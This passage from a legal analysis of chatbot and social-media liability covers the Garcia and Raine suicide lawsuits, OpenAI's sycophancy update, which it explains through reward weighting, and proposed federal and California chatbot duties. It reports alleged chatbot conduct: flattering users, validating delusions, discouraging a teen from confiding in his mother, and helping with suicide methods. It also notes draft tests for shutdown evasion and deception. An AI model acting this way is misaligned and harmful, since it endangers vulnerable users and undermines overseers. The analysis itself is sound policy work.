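The courts' reply is weaker when the harm depends on what the videos are about. K.G.M. testified that social media had made her feel anxious, depressed and more insecure about herself. An instruction to disregard content makes jurors assess how design features contributed to such an injury while ignoring the content those features interacted with.

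A government can avoid having to separate features from content by suing over what a company said about itself. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). The jurors found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms. They could do so by comparing the company's statements with the facts, without deciding whether a feature or a post had caused a particular child's injury.

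### The Ninth Circuit ruling and the states' settlement

Meta had meanwhile asked the Ninth Circuit to review Gonzalez Rogers's later rulings on claims by states, school districts and local governments. She had largely allowed those claims to proceed but found that Section 230 limited them significantly. A ruling from the appeals court might have settled which features plaintiffs could sue over.

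On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeal because it had come too early. American courts usually allow one appeal, after the case is over. They make an exception for defendants who have a right not to face trial, as some government officials do. The judges held that Section 230 gives a company only a defence against liability, which it can raise on appeal after losing a trial. They did not decide whether Section 230 bars claims about design.

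The digital rights group EFF called this result "absurd". It pointed to Section 230's provision that "no cause of action may be brought" under an inconsistent state law, words the court had treated as possibly redundant. EFF considers protection from the lawsuit itself important for free speech online. In explaining the ruling, the privacy organisation EPIC stressed the opposing concern that a company able to appeal each decision separately could prolong a case indefinitely and make it far more expensive.

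The states' trial opened in Oakland later that month and ended within days. On August 26, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and change Facebook and Instagram to settle the claims of 47 states, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. The same day, Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal with the 29 states in the federal case, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. The states had accused Meta of designing its features to be addictive, hiding their dangers, and illegally collecting young children's data.

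Some of the promised changes closely match claims that Gonzalez Rogers had barred in the individual cases. Meta will put a "hard cap" on children's daily use, although she had found that a lawsuit over missing default limits would force a platform to publish less. It will also stop push notifications during weekday school hours, and she had barred claims about the timing of notifications. Meta will also limit features such as "like" counts and introduce controls on content about eating disorders and self-harm.

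The settlement is good evidence that time limits and notifications can technically be separated from content, because Meta has agreed to change them while continuing to run both platforms. This suggests that the main obstacle in the 2023 ruling was legal. The settlement does not establish that Section 230 permits claims over these features, since a company can agree to changes that a court might have no power to order.

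### Text that a company's own model generates

These cases give two reasons for applying a duty of care to individual features. The ordinary reason is that a company chose the feature and can change it. The second, which is specific to platforms, is that plaintiffs who blamed the posts themselves would lose under Section 230. Section 230 therefore explains much of the effort that judges and lawyers have put into separating a feed from the videos in it.

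Section 230 protects a service only for information that *another* person or company provided, so it applies poorly to text that a company's own AI model generates. Under the statute, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information is a provider of it. A company that runs a chatbot seems at least partly responsible for the answers the chatbot writes.

Snap allegedly used data about each person's activity to send trophies and similar awards to frequent Snapchat users. In its ruling, the Northern District of California treated notifications about these awards as Snap's own content, which Section 230 does not protect. By the same reasoning, an answer that a company's model writes in response to a user's question is probably the company's own content.

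A developer could reply that the model learned from other people's writing, or that the user asked for the answer. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held a roommate-matching website responsible for a questionnaire that required users to state characteristics such as their family status, because the questions themselves contributed to unlawful discrimination. The site was not responsible for what users chose to write in an open comments box. A chatbot that displays a paragraph from someone else's web page looks somewhat like the comments box. But if a user asks a general question and the model supplies the dangerous details, the company has done much more than provide a space for other people's writing.

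So a plaintiff who sues over a chatbot's answer may not need to separate a harmful feature from the content. She could blame the answer itself, the training that made such answers likely, or the decision to release the model, and she could show the jury the conversation. K.G.M.'s lawyers, by contrast, had to argue about a feed as though the videos in it did not matter.

The First Amendment still gives plaintiffs a reason to base their claims on features rather than content. Section 230 did not protect the notifications about Snap's awards, but Gonzalez Rogers held that the First Amendment protected their timing and frequency because the notifications were the company's own speech. An AI developer could argue that its model's answers are also its own speech. A claim over weak age checks would avoid that defence, since the developer could improve the checks without changing what the model writes.

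However, the developer would find it hard to use the Section 230 and free-speech defences together. To invoke Section 230, it would have to attribute the model's words to someone else, but its strongest free-speech argument would be that they are its own expression. Gonzalez Rogers refused to protect appearance filters partly because the companies described them as tools for users and did not claim to be expressing anything through them. A court may likewise refuse to protect a model's words if the developer says nobody chose them.

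Product liability raises a similar problem. If a chatbot told a forager that a deadly mushroom was safe to eat, the developer could cite *Winter* and argue that the advice was an idea, not a product. The forager might answer that courts have treated inaccurate navigational charts as products because users rely on them for exact facts. He could also sue for negligence, as K.G.M. did, since a negligence claim does not require that a product caused the injury.

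## The chatbot death lawsuits: trained behaviour treated as a design choice

The social media plaintiffs blamed parts that engineers had built separately, such as autoplay. Families who sue chatbot companies over a death also blame the way the chatbot talks. They say it flattered the user, posed as a friend or kept prolonging the conversation. These tendencies come largely from training rather than from code written line by line, but the families' lawyers call them design choices and sue over them as defects. The two best-known cases, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*, concern teenage boys who died by suicide.

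### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app for messaging chatbots that play characters, many of them fictional. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked at Google, which refused to release their earlier chatbot model, LaMDA, citing its safety and fairness policies. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, downloaded the app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and over. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones* and wrote in a journal that he had fallen in love with one of them. He withdrew from his family and quit his basketball team. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it, sent the character a few last messages and died by suicide.

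His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024. The defendants asked the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway let nearly all the claims continue. She had to assume at that stage that Garcia's account was true.

The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service, which would have ended the product liability claims. Conway held that it was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She then separated Garcia's complaints about the app's design from those about its content, much as the federal judge in the social media cases had done. The design complaints were that the app did not check ages, had no way to report problems, did not let users exclude indecent content, and had characters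 with human mannerisms. The content complaints concerned the sexual nature of some conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide.

The mannerisms fit this division badly. Some belong to the interface, such as the dots shown while a character is supposedly typing, but others are text the model generates, such as "Uhm" or a nervous stutter. Conway described the characters as "programmed to employ human mannerisms" and treated all of this as design. An "Uhm" therefore counts as part of the product while a remark about suicide counts as an idea, although the same model produces both, and she offered no test for telling them apart. She also reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", which would let a plaintiff recover for one by tracing it to a design choice.

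Garcia also claimed that Google was liable as the maker of a defective component, the language model itself. She alleged that the model's human-like manner was a defect because it led Sewell to read too much meaning into its words. Conway allowed this claim, so a model can at least arguably be defective separately from the app that uses it. Conway also found it plausible that Google knew of the defect, because its employees had studied the dangers of its models. Goldman points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the court could not yet consider evidence of what Google had done to correct the problem.

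In response to the negligence claim, the defendants argued that they owed Sewell no duty because they had no special relationship with him. Conway agreed that controlling an app is unlike having custody of a person. But Florida law also imposes a duty on anyone whose conduct creates a foreseeable risk that they can control, and Conway found that the defendants' decision to release Character.AI to the public had created such a risk.

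Conway left open the largest defence, which is that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech that users have a right to receive. She accepted that the defendants could raise their users' rights but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. She relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's suggestion that perhaps no human has expressed anything when a company leaves a choice to an AI tool. The free-speech group FIRE calls her analysis "cursory" in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. Her analysis was provisional, and a higher court that classed a model's words as speech could extend the same protection to its flattery.

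The case settled before a higher court could review Conway's reasoning or a jury could decide whether a human-like manner is a defect. A court filing of January 7, 2026 showed that Garcia had settled with all the defendants, who also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, Duffy reported for CNN. The terms were not immediately available. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Other courts may find Conway's reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

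### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for homework help in September 2024. Within months he was telling it about his anxiety and his thoughts of suicide. He died on April 11, 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that ChatGPT, then running on the GPT-4o model, discouraged Adam from confiding in his mother, answered his questions about methods and offered to help write a suicide note.

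The complaint calls his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". OpenAI could have changed some of those alleged choices much more easily than others.

| Alleged defect | Kind | What OpenAI would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| A memory that stored intimate details | Interface feature | Switch the memory off or limit what it keeps |
| Availability at all hours | Interface feature | Limit the length or timing of sessions |
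| No outright refusal to discuss self-harm | Safeguard | Restore an earlier rule |
| Conversations that continued after Adam disclosed suicide attempts | Safeguard | End the session or start an emergency procedure |
| Flattery and constant validation | Trained behaviour | Train the model with different rewards |
| Human-like warmth | Trained behaviour | Train the model with different rewards |
| Persistent invitations to keep talking | Mostly trained behaviour | Train the model with different rewards |

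Memory resembles autoplay, since ChatGPT can answer questions without it. The allegations about safeguards are the most precise because they include dates. According to the complaint, ChatGPT was set in 2022 to refuse outright when a user asked about self-harm. On May 8, 2024, five days before GPT-4o launched, OpenAI allegedly replaced that rule with an instruction to give users "a space" to "feel heard and understood" and never to quit the conversation. In February 2025, the complaint alleges, it removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care in risky situations".

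The family also alleges that OpenAI's monitoring software scored every message and flagged 377 for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than twenty a week by April. ChatGPT's memory had recorded that Adam was 16, yet ChatGPT did not end the session even after he disclosed a suicide attempt. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) also reports an allegation that OpenAI already used technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

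Some safeguards are themselves trained behaviour, which can weaken as a conversation goes on. ChatGPT is trained to direct people to crisis hotlines, and OpenAI said that some of its safeguards might fail in longer conversations, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). A separate filter that checks each message and cuts off the session would be easier for a court to inspect and for OpenAI to add than a trained safeguard.

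OpenAI denies liability. According to AllMind's news summary, *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, the company answered that Adam had broken its terms of use, that ChatGPT had offered him crisis resources more than 100 times, and that Section 230 protects it. The crisis referrals show that a safeguard was working, but they also suggest that the system repeatedly detected the danger while the conversations continued.

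On February 3, 2026, in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy combined the case with eleven other lawsuits for joint management. OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. The lawyers who asked for the combination argued that their clients had used the same version of the same product.

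Murphy's order also paused arguments over whether the complaints state valid claims, so it left the alleged defects undecided. No court appears to have ruled on them by early December 2026. The litigation is still growing. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the families, announced three more suits on October 16.

### How an update made ChatGPT flatter its users

The Raines allege that OpenAI made GPT-4o sycophantic on purpose, to keep people using it. A company can also produce a flattering model by accident, as OpenAI did with an update in April 2025. That update came out two weeks after Adam's death, so it cannot have affected him. But *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's unusually detailed account of the mistake, shows what kinds of decisions lead to a trained behaviour.

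OpenAI had issued five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching it in May 2024. Each update involved new post-training, including reinforcement learning in which several reward signals scored the model's answers. Separate signals might measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Engineers decide how much each signal counts.

The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and the other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

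A simplified example with invented numbers illustrates the effect. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan and the model writes two answers, one candid and one flattering. The total reward is

*R* = *w* × (main score) + (1 − *w*) × (user-feedback score)

where *w* is the weight that engineers give to the main signal.

| Answer | Main score | User-feedback score | Total when *w* = 0.8 | Total when *w* = 0.5 |
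|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Lowering the weight shifts training from favouring the candid answer to favouring the flattering one, although the scores are unchanged and no engineer has asked for flattery. Over many prompts, the model learns to flatter in general. OpenAI's updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

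Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding and general behaviour, and the results looked good. Its safety tests concentrated on malicious users, although they also covered questions about suicide and health. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. That result was weak evidence, because the test relied partly on the same thumbs-up data that had helped cause the problem.

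Only the human testers noticed a problem. Some reported that the model "felt" slightly off, though they didn't identify sycophancy as the reason. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but the release process included no test for either. The company had to decide whether to act on its testers' unease or its users' approval. It released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

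OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the measurements looked good, and to let volunteers try some updates early. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to refine its training techniques to steer the model away from flattery.

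Trained behaviour is therefore separable to some extent. OpenAI could not delete the flattery like a button, but it could suppress much of it with new instructions, or remove it by restoring an older version and giving up the update's other changes, such as fresher data. OpenAI also tests many training adjustments separately before combining them, so it can compare models trained with and without a particular reward signal. This is the closest equivalent to turning off autoplay for half of an app's users. But separate tests can mislead, since each change in the April update had looked beneficial alone and the trouble seems to have come from the combination.

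OpenAI released a sycophantic model even though its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. A duty to write good instructions would be easy to check, but it would not cover the training rewards that shaped the model's behaviour.

### What a safer design would look like

Someone harmed by the withdrawn update could easily point to a reasonable alternative design, because the previous version of GPT-4o was safer and already existed, and OpenAI restored it within days. The Raines can't do the same, because the restored version was probably the one Adam had used in his last weeks, or very close to it.

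The plaintiffs could instead propose a *different reward signal*, with GPT-4o trained to agree less and to encourage users to seek help from other people. An expert witness would have to show that such a model was practicable in 2024, that it would have remained useful, and that it would have behaved differently with Adam. The best evidence would be OpenAI's internal comparisons of models trained with different rewards, which the plaintiffs can see only if a court orders the company to hand them over. OpenAI could reply that warmth helps many lonely or distressed users, so a colder model would have drawbacks too. The jury would have to weigh those drawbacks against the danger, as the jurors in the Ford Escort case had to weigh a stiffer seat against a yielding one.

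A *further test* is harder to describe as a design, because a test does not make a model safer unless the company acts on the result. It fits negligence better, since a jury could find that a careful developer would have tested for a risk its staff were already discussing. OpenAI added sycophancy tests immediately after the April failure, which suggests that the burden of doing so, Learned Hand's *B*, was small. The family would still have to show that a test in 2024 would have revealed a problem serious enough to change the model that Adam used.

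The same difficulty affects a *delayed release*. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's executives compressed GPT-4o's safety testing and overrode recommendations to postpone the launch. If they did, they may have been careless, but a month's delay would have helped Adam only if OpenAI had used it to find and correct whatever harmed him. This claim concerns the decision to release the model, and Conway likewise based the duty in Garcia's negligence claim on a release decision. A court could judge OpenAI's decision from emails and test records without deciding what a better model would have been like.

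For the Raines, the safeguards are a simpler alternative than any of these. By the family's account, OpenAI had once used an outright refusal rule, so it could hardly call the rule impracticable. It could argue that the rule was worse, since a refusal might leave a suicidal person feeling rejected when he asked for help. Ending a session carries a similar risk unless it puts the user in touch with a person. A jury can weigh these possibilities without learning how reinforcement learning works, which is a good reason for plaintiffs to put safeguards ahead of the model's personality in their case.

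### When the user harms someone else

Garcia and the Raines sued over the deaths of users, but other plaintiffs are suing on behalf of people who may never have used the chatbot. In August 2025, according to police, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their Connecticut home. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had "validated a user's paranoid delusions about his own mother", Fortune (2025) reported. Soelberg's own estate brought a separate federal case over his suicide. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to put that case on hold while the state case continued, according to Daily Journal (2026). His ruling concerned the overlap between the two lawsuits and did not consider whether ChatGPT was defective.

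The Adams case extends liability to a new kind of victim, but the alleged defect is still a propensity, ChatGPT's tendency to agree with a man who was losing touch with reality. A model trained to question his beliefs would have been a better product for him and safer for his mother. By contrast, the nerve-agent assistant imagined earlier would be dangerous because its instructions were accurate, and training for accuracy is also what makes it useful to a pharmacy student. A plaintiff would have to propose more than a change in the model's manner, either a less knowledgeable model or a safeguard that kept its knowledge from people who would misuse it.

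The Raine case touches on this problem because answering questions about suicide methods is a capability of ChatGPT. But the family's complaint is that ChatGPT should have refused, so their claim is again about a safeguard. Some product liability bills address more directly whether a general capability can itself be a defect.

Foreseeability is also harder to prove when a user attacks someone else. A woman has sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. A plaintiff might respond by pointing to monitoring records like those in Adam Raine's case. If a company's software had flagged one user's messages hundreds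 of times, the company would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger he posed, at least to himself.

The first claim listed in Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), ahead of design defect, is negligent entrustment, which does not require the plaintiff to propose a safer model. The usual example of this tort is lending a car to someone who is obviously drunk. The lender is careless even if the car works perfectly. Applied to a chatbot, the duty would cover the decision to keep serving a particular user after warning signs appeared, and a company could comply by suspending that user's account.

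## Chatbot bills: from features to development and foreseeable capability

Families can sue a chatbot company only after someone is harmed. In 2025 and 2026, legislators tried to write duties that would apply sooner. They had to decide what those duties should apply to, since a chatbot's worst conduct seldom comes from a separate feature like autoplay. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who sponsors the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), drafted a federal duty covering the "design, development, and operation" of a chatbot. California's legislature passed AB 1064, which would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were "foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behaviours.

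### Blackburn's duty of care for chatbots

Blackburn released the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act as a discussion draft on March 18, 2026. The short name is an acronym of the U.S. Senate bill's full title, which begins *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate*. Two days later, the law firm Barnes & Thornburg noted in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) that she had not formally introduced it, and Blackburn still called it a discussion draft in an article published on April 27.

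Title IV of the draft reproduces KOSA, including its duty over design features, and Title I adapts that duty to chatbots.

| | Title IV (KOSA) | Title I (chatbots) |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty | Covered platforms | Developers of AI chatbots |
| What requires care | "the creation and implementation of any design feature" | "the design, development, and operation of such chatbot" |
| Whom it protects | Minors | Users of any age |
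| Which harms | Seven listed groups | Any harm the developer could reasonably foresee |
| Link to the harm | The feature is a contributing factor | Design, development and operation were contributing factors |
| Exceptions | Searches and requests by minors; users' protected viewpoints | None |

The duty in Title I applies to a product, both in its design and in its daily use. Suppose a chatbot repeatedly tells a lonely student that his friends don't deserve him. Under Title IV, an attorney general would have to describe this behavior as a component that makes minors use the service more. Under Title I, she could show that the company built and ran a chatbot that behaved this way, and that reasonable care would have prevented it.

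The draft also makes it hard for a developer to argue that nobody programmed the behaviour. Its general definitions, which apply to Title I, describe a chatbot partly as software whose responses are "not fully predetermined by the developer", so the lack of pre-written answers is part of what brings a system under the duty.

The adaptation is careless in places. One clause, read literally, requires that design, development *and* operation all contributed to the harm, so a company that switched off a good filter after launch might argue that only its operation was at fault. A court would probably reject that reading because it would defeat much of the duty. Another clause lets a state attorney general sue when a "covered platform" violates Title I, although Title I places its duty on developers.

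### Whether "development" includes training

The draft does not define "development". In engineering, the word ordinarily includes training. The definition of a chatbot supports that reading, because training produces responses that no one has predetermined. If "development" meant only writing the app's interface, it would add little to "design".

The best contrary argument is that the duty applies to developing a *chatbot*, which the draft defines as a service or application. A tutoring company can build one on a model it rents from somebody else. It chooses the model, writes the standing instructions and adds filters, but it has no access to the training rewards. Title I plainly applies to the tutoring company. It is unclear whether the model's maker also counts as a "developer" of that chatbot, because Title I does not define this term either. Google faced a similar question in the *Garcia*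 case, as the alleged maker of a component in Character.AI's app.

A separate product liability title in the same draft is much more explicit. It defines "design" to include the choice of training data, training, testing, fine-tuning, and even "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear" in the product. The definition applies only within that title, but a regulator could cite it as evidence of what the drafters meant by similar words in Title I. A developer could reply that the drafters knew how to mention training and chose not to there.

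When one company both trains the model and runs the chatbot, "development" probably includes post-training. OpenAI's decision in April 2025 to reward ChatGPT for answers that users liked would then fall within the duty. Pretraining is a harder case because it comes before any particular chatbot exists, and the resulting weights may also run a coding tool or a search engine.

### Users and everyone else

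Title I protects only "users", including adults, although the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists it under "Protecting Children". It does not protect people whom a user harms. If ChatGPT did reinforce Stein-Erik Soelberg's delusions, as the lawsuits allege, an attorney general could rely on Title I over his death but not his mother's, unless she had also used the chatbot.

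The nerve-agent assistant imagined earlier shows how much this word matters. KOSA's duty could not apply to it, mainly because no design feature supplies knowledge of chemistry. Title I would largely remove that obstacle, since a developer could be careless in building and running the assistant as a whole. But Title I would still not protect the victims at the concert, because they were not using the assistant.

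Congress could easily replace "users" with "any person". The duty would then resemble ordinary negligence law, with a federal regulator added. But it would still apply only to chatbots, so it might not cover a model that a company used internally to write software, or one that escaped during testing.

### What the Federal Trade Commission would specify

Title I instructs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to write rules establishing "minimum reasonable safeguards", but sets no deadline and suggests no topics. A developer that broke the duty would face the penalties for violating an FTC rule on unfair or deceptive practices. State attorneys general could also seek court orders and damages on behalf of residents, but Title I gives users no right to sue.

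Fox Rothschild's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Bill Sets Direction for Future US AI Regulation* (2026), another law firm's analysis, calls the duty "vague" but considers that problem mitigated by the instruction to the FTC. The instruction would help, but the word "minimum" implies that the duty could require more than the rules do, and nothing in Title I provides that a company meeting the rules has also met the duty.

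The duty's reach in practice would depend on which rules the FTC chose. Rules requiring crisis referrals, age checks and reminders to take a break would mostly govern features, however "development" was interpreted. The FTC could instead require developers to test for sycophancy before each release and record how they responded to the results. An inspector could check those records, which would bear directly on training.

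An earlier outline from December 2025, the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, gave more guidance by requiring regular assessments of how algorithms, "engagement mechanics" and data practices contribute to psychological, physical, financial and exploitative harms. The March text dropped this requirement, although the FTC could perhaps restore something similar by rule.

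### Separate provisions for frontier models

The draft deals specifically with weapons and loss of control in Title VI, not Title I. Title VI applies to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers must take part in an evaluation program at the Department of Energy and, on request, hand over materials that may include code, training data and weights. The program would estimate the likelihood of incidents such as an AI system evading shutdown, deceiving its operators or helping a foreign adversary build a weapon. Its testers would try to defeat a system's safeguards at least as skilfully as real attackers would.

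A developer may not release a model outside its own custody until it complies, and violations cost at least $1 million a day. But to comply, a developer has only to take part and supply information. Title VI sets no result that a model must achieve, so a developer could receive an alarming report and release the model anyway. The department would use what it learned to recommend permanent rules to Congress within 360 days of the law's enactment.

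The draft requires reasonable care over chatbots. For the models that could do the most damage, it requires testing but imposes no explicit duty to act on the results. The two titles could still interact. If the department reported that a model often encouraged users to harm themselves, its developer could hardly argue to the FTC that such harm was unforeseeable. A warning about nerve agents would matter less under Title I, because most of the likely victims would not be users.

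The December outline would also have required large frontier developers to write and implement protocols against catastrophic risk, a requirement the March draft omits. The idea of a duty of care over such risks returned in September 2026, when Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that senators were considering whether to let the commerce secretary request proof that AI developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

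### The case for the duty and the case against it

In *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence*, Blackburn (2026) argues that the companies behind planes, coffee pots, theme parks and prescriptions all owe their customers a duty of care, and that "Big Tech" is the one exception. This exaggerates the state of the law. The judge in *Garcia* found that a chatbot company could owe an ordinary duty of care under Florida law, and a jury held Meta and YouTube negligent a month before Blackburn's article appeared. Her comparison also leaves out that regulators make planes and medicines safe largely through detailed standards and approval before sale, which do much more than a general duty to be careful does on its own.

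Brandie Nonnecke of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports the draft, makes a better argument in *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* (2026). She accepts that negligence and product liability already apply to chatbots, but points out that courts provide remedies only after an injury. A statutory duty would oblige companies to look for foreseeable risks and monitor for new ones. She adds that the duty need not overwhelm small firms, because what counts as reasonable depends on a company's resources. This answer is incomplete, since a start-up can rent a large company's model and offer an equally persuasive chatbot.

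The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, opposes the draft in *AI and Kids’ Safety Need Separate Solutions, Not New Problems*. It objects that Title I copies KOSA's vague language and is so broad that it would expose developers to "a minefield of litigation" and divert money from safety work to lawyers. It also criticises other provisions, including the requirement that every chatbot verify its users' ages and the ban on AI companions for minors. It argues that the ban would deprive children of useful practice in social skills and leave the underlying risks unaddressed.

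The complaint about vagueness is stronger for Title I than for KOSA. Courts have long applied the standard of "reasonable care", but Title I doesn't list the harms a developer must consider, as KOSA does for platforms. It would apply equally to a suicide, a bad investment and a failed exam if the developer could have foreseen them. The complaint about litigation is weaker, because only the FTC and the states could enforce Title I. Most of the new lawsuits would come from other parts of the draft, which create a private right to sue over defective AI and repeal Section 230 after two years.

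### AB 1064 and the test of foreseeable capability

California considered two chatbot bills in 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla, and vetoed AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan.

SB 243 mainly regulates procedures and warnings. *SB 1119* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill, summarizes SB 243's requirements. A company offering a companion chatbot must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content that promotes suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts. When the company knows a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI and, by default, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take "reasonable measures" to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit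 images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. A person injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

A regulator can check most of SB 243's requirements by reading the company's protocol and opening a test account. But a company could meet many of them and still have a dangerous chatbot. The law is most specific about requiring referrals to crisis resources, and OpenAI says ChatGPT gave Adam Raine such referrals more than 100 times.

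This weakness divided the bill's supporters. According to CalMatters (2025), late changes won over a technology trade group, which said SB 243 would avoid "an overbroad ban on AI products". Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight, which campaign for child safety online, thought the legislature had conceded too much, so they backed AB 1064 instead.

The California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025) focused on the chatbot's behaviour. It would have barred companies from offering children any companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behaviour, including encouraging a child towards self-harm, suicidal thoughts or violence, and engaging in sexually explicit interactions. Newsday reported that the state attorney general could have sought $25,000 per violation.

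The bill required the finished product to lack the listed capabilities, but the company could achieve this by retraining the model, filtering its output or excluding children altogether. This seems to avoid the problem of separability, because no one would have to establish which feature caused a harmful answer, or whether the cause lay in the training data or the rewards. However, it would be difficult to show that a product lacked those capabilities.

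Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025. He supported its aim, but feared that its broad restrictions might unintentionally prevent minors from using these products at all. *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), from Common Sense Media, the bill's sponsor, attributed the veto to lobbying. The industry did campaign hard, but Newsom's objection deserves an answer regardless of its source, and basic statistics give it considerable support.

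### What clean tests can prove

Suppose a company wants to show that its companion chatbot will not encourage a child to self-harm. It runs 3,000 test conversations and finds no failure. Let *p* be the chance of a failure in any one conversation. If the conversations are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect another, the chance that all 3,000 go well is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰

The company cannot conclude that *p* is zero, because a small enough *p* would usually produce the same clean result. It can calculate a 95% upper bound, the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

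(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

The bound is about 0.1%, or one conversation in a thousand. (Dividing 3 by the number of clean tests gives the approximate bound.) If children have 10 million conversations with the chatbot, a 0.1% failure rate would produce 10,000 failures. The true number might be far lower, even zero, but the tests do not rule out 10,000.

More testing lowers the bound slowly.

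| Clean test conversations | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 10 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The company would need three times as many test conversations as real ones to bring the bound down to one expected failure. If the chatbot failed once in 100,000 conversations, the company would have a 97% chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 tests, but about 100 of the 10 million real conversations would go badly.

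These figures are optimistic because they depend on the test conversations resembling real ones. Most test conversations are probably short, whereas Adam Raine talked to ChatGPT for months, and OpenAI has acknowledged that some safeguards may weaken in long exchanges. If the 3,000 tests are slight variations on 50 scripts, they provide much less evidence than 3,000 separate conversations would. The figures also depend on recognising every failure. An automated grader that missed half of them would double the bound to 0.2%, or 20,000 failures. The result also applies only to the version tested, and OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year.

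Evidence of a violation is far easier to obtain. One transcript in which the chatbot encourages a child to self-harm shows that it is capable of doing so. A prosecutor could find that transcript in a lawsuit or a newspaper, and no number of clean tests would disprove that capability. If a court counted each harmful conversation as a separate violation of AB 1064, 10,000 of them would have exposed a company to penalties of $250 million.

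### How a court might have read "foreseeably"

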